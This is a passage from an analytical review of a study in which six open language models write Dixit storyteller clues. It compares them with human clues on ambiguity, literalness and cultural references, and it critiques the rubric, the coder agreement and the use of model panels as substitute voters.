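Kommers and colleagues made the most direct comparison by having models write clues for cards that people had already played, to test for "ambiguity collapse". Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour introduced the term in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) for cases in which a model gives a single reading of something that has several legitimate ones, for example when it decides whether a post counts as "hate speech". Dixit tests the related ability to write something that leaves room for several readings, but a model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

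Six open models wrote 4,200 clues, two per model for each of the 350 recorded boards. They wrote one clue with only the rules and the other with the longer prompt about how other players would interpret the clue. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-35B, ERNIE-4.5-VL (28 billion parameters), Kimi-VL (16 billion) and GLM-4.6V-Flash (9 billion). Kommers and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in the models that offer it.

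On the board where a person had said "Let it go", the models gave these clues. The number after each clue is its average rating from two model coders, where 2 means suitably ambiguous and 3 means over-specific.

| Model | With only the rules | With the longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | "A woman in a long blue cloak" (3) | "The lone wanderer in the vast, silent expanse" (2) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | "Girl in green coat in snow" (3) | "Cold winds of change are coming" (2) |
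| Qwen3.8-27B | "Long hair blowing in wind" (3) | "Walking through frozen tears" (2) |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | "A figure in a long cloak" (3) | "A lonely wanderer in a long coat" (3) |
| Kimi-VL | "A woman with a head injury" (2) | "A beacon of hope amidst despair" (2) |
| Gemma 3 27B | "Lost in wintry contemplation" (2) | "Lost in quiet contemplation" (2) |

"Let it go" also got a 2. None of the twelve model clues refers to *Frozen*, or to any other film, song or story. When given only the rules, four of the six models described the woman's clothes or hair. With the longer prompt, they mostly wrote vague, melancholy phrases instead.

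### The rubric and the human coders

Each coder saw a clue with its five cards, chose the card that seemed to be the target, and then gave four ratings.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Too vague for a confident choice | One card is plausible, but real doubt remains | Only one card fits |
| Situatedness | General English is enough | Needs widely shared cultural knowledge | Needs specialised knowledge, such as a line from a particular film |
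| Literalness | No literal description | Some | Mainly describes what the picture shows |
| Figurativeness | No figurative language | Some | Mainly metaphor, allusion or similar |

A clue can be both literal and figurative, so the two qualities are separate. For example, "David and Goliath" is an allusion, but it also describes what is visible on a card with two figures of very different sizes.

Five of the researchers coded 150 clues without knowing which ones people had written. The model clues in this set came from only two models, both given versions of the longer prompt.

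| Average rating by the human coders | People (78 clues) | Gemma 3 27B (35 clues) | Qwen3.5-35B (37 clues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.93 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Situatedness | 1.82 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Literalness | 1.55 | 1.86 | 2.55 |
| Figurativeness | 2.37 | 2.25 | 1.64 |

Qwen's clues were much too specific, while Gemma's were about as ambiguous as people's. Neither model made many cultural references.

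The coders had helped to design the study, and Kommers and colleagues say they added the situatedness rating after noticing that people used references and models didn't. Hiding who wrote each clue only partly prevents bias, because a coder who expects models to avoid references could guess that "Christina Rossetti" came from a person. But the gap in situatedness is probably too large for the coders' expectations to explain fully, and Balepur and colleagues had noticed the same difference in their own games.

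Individual coders probably agreed less than the reported figures suggest. Kommers and colleagues report values from 0.86 to 0.93 for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. But a single coder's calibration ratings had a correlation of only 0.60 with the average of the other four. If individual coders agreed at 0.87, that correlation should have been about 0.91. The figures are much more consistent if alpha describes the reliability of all five coders' average, in which case the agreement between individual coders on calibration was only about 0.46. The averages in the table are still usable, but a single coder's rating of one clue is not very reliable.

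### All 4,200 clues

Kommers and colleagues used two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, to rate the full set. On the 150 clues people had coded, each model's ratings matched the human average about as well as one human coder's ratings matched those of the other four.

When the prompt contained only the rules, both model coders labeled 28% of Gemma's clues, 41% of Kimi-VL's and 93% of GLM's as over-specific, compared with 2% of people's clues on the same boards. No person coded any of the clues from this prompt, so these percentages depend entirely on the model coders. They are still believable, because a clue like "A figure in a long cloak" leaves little to interpret.

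Size does not explain the differences. GLM was the smallest model and did worst, but Qwen3.8-27B, which is the same size as Gemma, did almost as badly. The two Qwen models got nearly identical ratings, even though one uses all its 27 billion parameters for every token and the other uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion.

The longer prompt made every model's clues less specific. The next table also shows how often the coders picked the right card.

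| Clue writer | Calibration, rules only | Calibration, longer prompt | Target found, rules only | Target found, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.96 | 2.21 | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.87 | 2.42 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.86 | 2.43 | 99% | 95% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 2.70 | 2.38 | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi-VL | 2.52 | 2.21 | 83% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.43 | 2.07 | 97% | 87% |

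People's clues had an average calibration of 2.01, and the coders found the target for 34% of them.

Figurative language did not always keep clues from being over-specific. With the longer prompt, GLM's clues were more figurative than people's (2.61 against 2.42), but both coders called 12% of them over-specific. A metaphor can identify a card as surely as a description can if it fits only one card on the table.

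Gemma came closest to people on the rubric. The coders called 98% of its clues calibrated when it had the longer prompt, compared with 97% of people's clues. Kommers and colleagues describe this as human-level, but the last column of the table shows that the coders found the target for 87% of these Gemma clues and only 34% of the human ones. If four voters each had an independent 87% chance of being right, all four would be right 57% of the time, and the storyteller would score nothing in those rounds.

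Part of this gap comes from the recorded distractors, which suit the human clue better than Gemma's. So the 87% figure probably overstates how obvious Gemma's clues are, but the rubric alone isn't enough to show that they would split players' guesses as well as people's clues do.

### What "calibrated" means here

The rubric puts 97% of the human clues in the ideal category, but real storytellers fail far more than 3% of the time. In the 200 four-player rounds from the archive, only 60% of clues achieved partial success.

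Those rounds were separate from the 350 boards, and an extra voter makes a split vote more likely. Players at five-card tables found the target 45% of the time. If their votes were as correlated as those in four-player games, about 69% of clues would achieve partial success, a rough estimate that is still far below 97%.

The two measures differ because a coder can have doubts about a clue that would not divide an audience. A coder can feel fairly sure of one card, see a case for another and rate the clue as calibrated, even if the card they chose is wrong. The model coders must have done this often, since they rated nearly all the human clues as calibrated but missed the target for two thirds of them. A clue that leads every voter to the same distractor could therefore get a perfect rating.

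Mistakes can also look like ambiguity. The clue "A woman with a head injury" seems to misdescribe the card, and none of the other models mentioned an injury, but it got the same rating as "Let it go".

The rubric is much better at detecting clues that are too obvious than clues that are too obscure. The coders called 97% of human clues calibrated and 2% over-specific, leaving hardly any as underspecified. The rubric still works for the main purpose, which was to test whether models are too literal. It is less suited to judging the longer prompt, which encourages vagueness, because coders may count an obscure clue as a success.

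Each of the 350 boards comes with the votes that the human clue received, so anyone could check whether the clues that divided real players got different ratings from those that didn't. The model clues have no such votes, so people would need to play with those clues to find out whether the longer prompt makes them succeed more often.

### References to shared culture

People's and models' clues differed more consistently in cultural references than in ambiguity. The model coders judged that 43% of people's clues needed some cultural knowledge, including 11% that needed specialised knowledge. Only 3.9% of the models' clues needed any. The rate was very low for every model under both prompts, even though the longer prompt lists allusions among the devices a good clue might use.

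The true figure for people may be above 43%. Human coders gave the clues in the smaller set a higher average for situatedness (1.82) than the model coders gave the 350 clues (1.46). For the smaller set, one researcher used Gemini and Google to look up possible references, so that the ratings would depend less on what each coder knew.

A person could choose from six cards the one that brought a song to mind, while the models were given a card that a person had already played. This difference cannot explain why a model gave no reference on the many boards where the person had found one, because the card clearly allowed it. It would be worth counting the models' references on those boards alone.

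The length limit is a better excuse for the models, because it may have discouraged references. Kommers and colleagues asked for three to six words, which is too long for many references. The limit rules out "Rapunzel", "Christina Rossetti" and "Metallica", all of which people used in the archive, while "Let it go" has exactly the minimum number of words. Kommers and colleagues found that length had little connection with how specific a model's clue was, but they did not test whether the minimum discouraged references. A prompt that allows one-word clues would show whether it did.

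The models probably know the films and songs in question. Kommers and colleagues cite *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models hold local cultural knowledge and use it when the prompt contains the right cues. An instruction to write for a particular culture may be less effective than a prompt that seems to come from someone who belongs to it, for instance because it uses British spelling. Neither Dixit prompt contains any information about the other players, which gives a storyteller some reason to avoid references altogether. However, people on the website often played with strangers and made references anyway.

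A clue can be ambiguous without a reference. More than half of the human clues had none, and nearly all of those must also have counted as calibrated. References are useful in Dixit because they can divide voters who recognize them from voters who don't. Large models have probably all read about the same popular films, so the clue "Let it go" might not divide a table of models as it divides people. A model that played only against other models might gain little from such clues.

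### A narrower range of clues

Kommers and colleagues also tested whether twelve simple features of the wording could distinguish people's clues from models' clues. These included the number of words, how common and how concrete the words are, and how many are nouns. No single feature worked very well. The number of words worked best. Given a random pair of one human and one model clue, choosing by word count would correctly identify the model's clue 74% of the time, partly because of the length limit.

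Using all twelve features together raised this to 92%. Almost every model clue (99.8%) fell within the usual range of human clues, but only 23% of human clues fell within the models' range. A person could easily have written any one of the models' clues, but people also write many other kinds.

Each model also had its own narrow style. The average Gemma clue and the average GLM clue were twice as far apart on these features as the average model clue and the average human clue. Other players could learn a model's style after a few rounds, which would make it hard to meet Kunda and Rabkina's condition that people shouldn't know which player is the machine.

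### Larger models

All six models in this comparison were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Larger models also gave mostly obvious clues in the tournament by Ahuja and colleagues, where Gemma 3 27B again gave the fewest obvious clues. Student raters, expert coders and several sets of model voters have therefore all judged Gemma 3 27B favorably. Other models now outperform it on most other tests, so it is a poor guide to what the best current models would do. A study of newer models would need human voters too, because a model that writes more sophisticated clues could also be better at reading them than the average player.

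### Models as a substitute audience

Human voters are slow and expensive, so replacing them with models would be convenient. Before settling on the rubric, Kommers and colleagues tried this with a panel of four small models: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3-8B.

Of the 200 human clues, 60.5% were partial successes with the panel and 60.0% with real players. But the two groups agreed on which clues had succeeded only about as often as expected by chance, and the share of voters who found the target correlated at only 0.29 between them.

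The matching totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because guessing alone would have given the panel 68%. Many different audiences could therefore end up near 60%, and differences in skill and the number of voters may have cancelled out by chance.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) study "digital twins", models that use detailed information about a particular person to predict that person's answers. The twins could reproduce an experiment's average result while providing little information about which people differed from it. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between twins' answers and those of the people they imitate.

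The same reasoning applies to clues. Shuffling the panel's 200 verdicts at random among the clues would leave the total at 60.5% but remove any information about individual clues. The real panel did only slightly better than this.

Researchers can combine many model verdicts with a smaller number of human ones, using the human verdicts to correct the models' average error. Wang and colleagues point out that this correction cannot add information about individuals that the predictions lack. The method reduces the number of human-judged clues needed for a given precision by an amount that depends on the square of the correlation between model and human verdicts. At a correlation of 0.29, even an unlimited supply of panel votes would reduce that number by only about 8%. At 0.53, which Kommers and colleagues would expect between two equivalent audiences of this size, the reduction would be about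 28%.

Kommers and colleagues conclude that the panel should be used only to compare groups of clues on the same boards. Even that requires an untested assumption, because people voted only on the human clues. If the small models on the panel guess model-written clues more easily than people do, the panel will make the models that wrote them look like worse storytellers than they are. If the small models misinterpret vague metaphors more often than people do, the panel could make those storytellers look better than they are.

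A low correlation also doesn't prove that models are unusually bad substitutes for people, because two groups of people might not agree any better. Showing the 200 human clues to a second human audience would test this. Adding some model clues to the test would also show whether people and models agree on which storytellers are too obvious.
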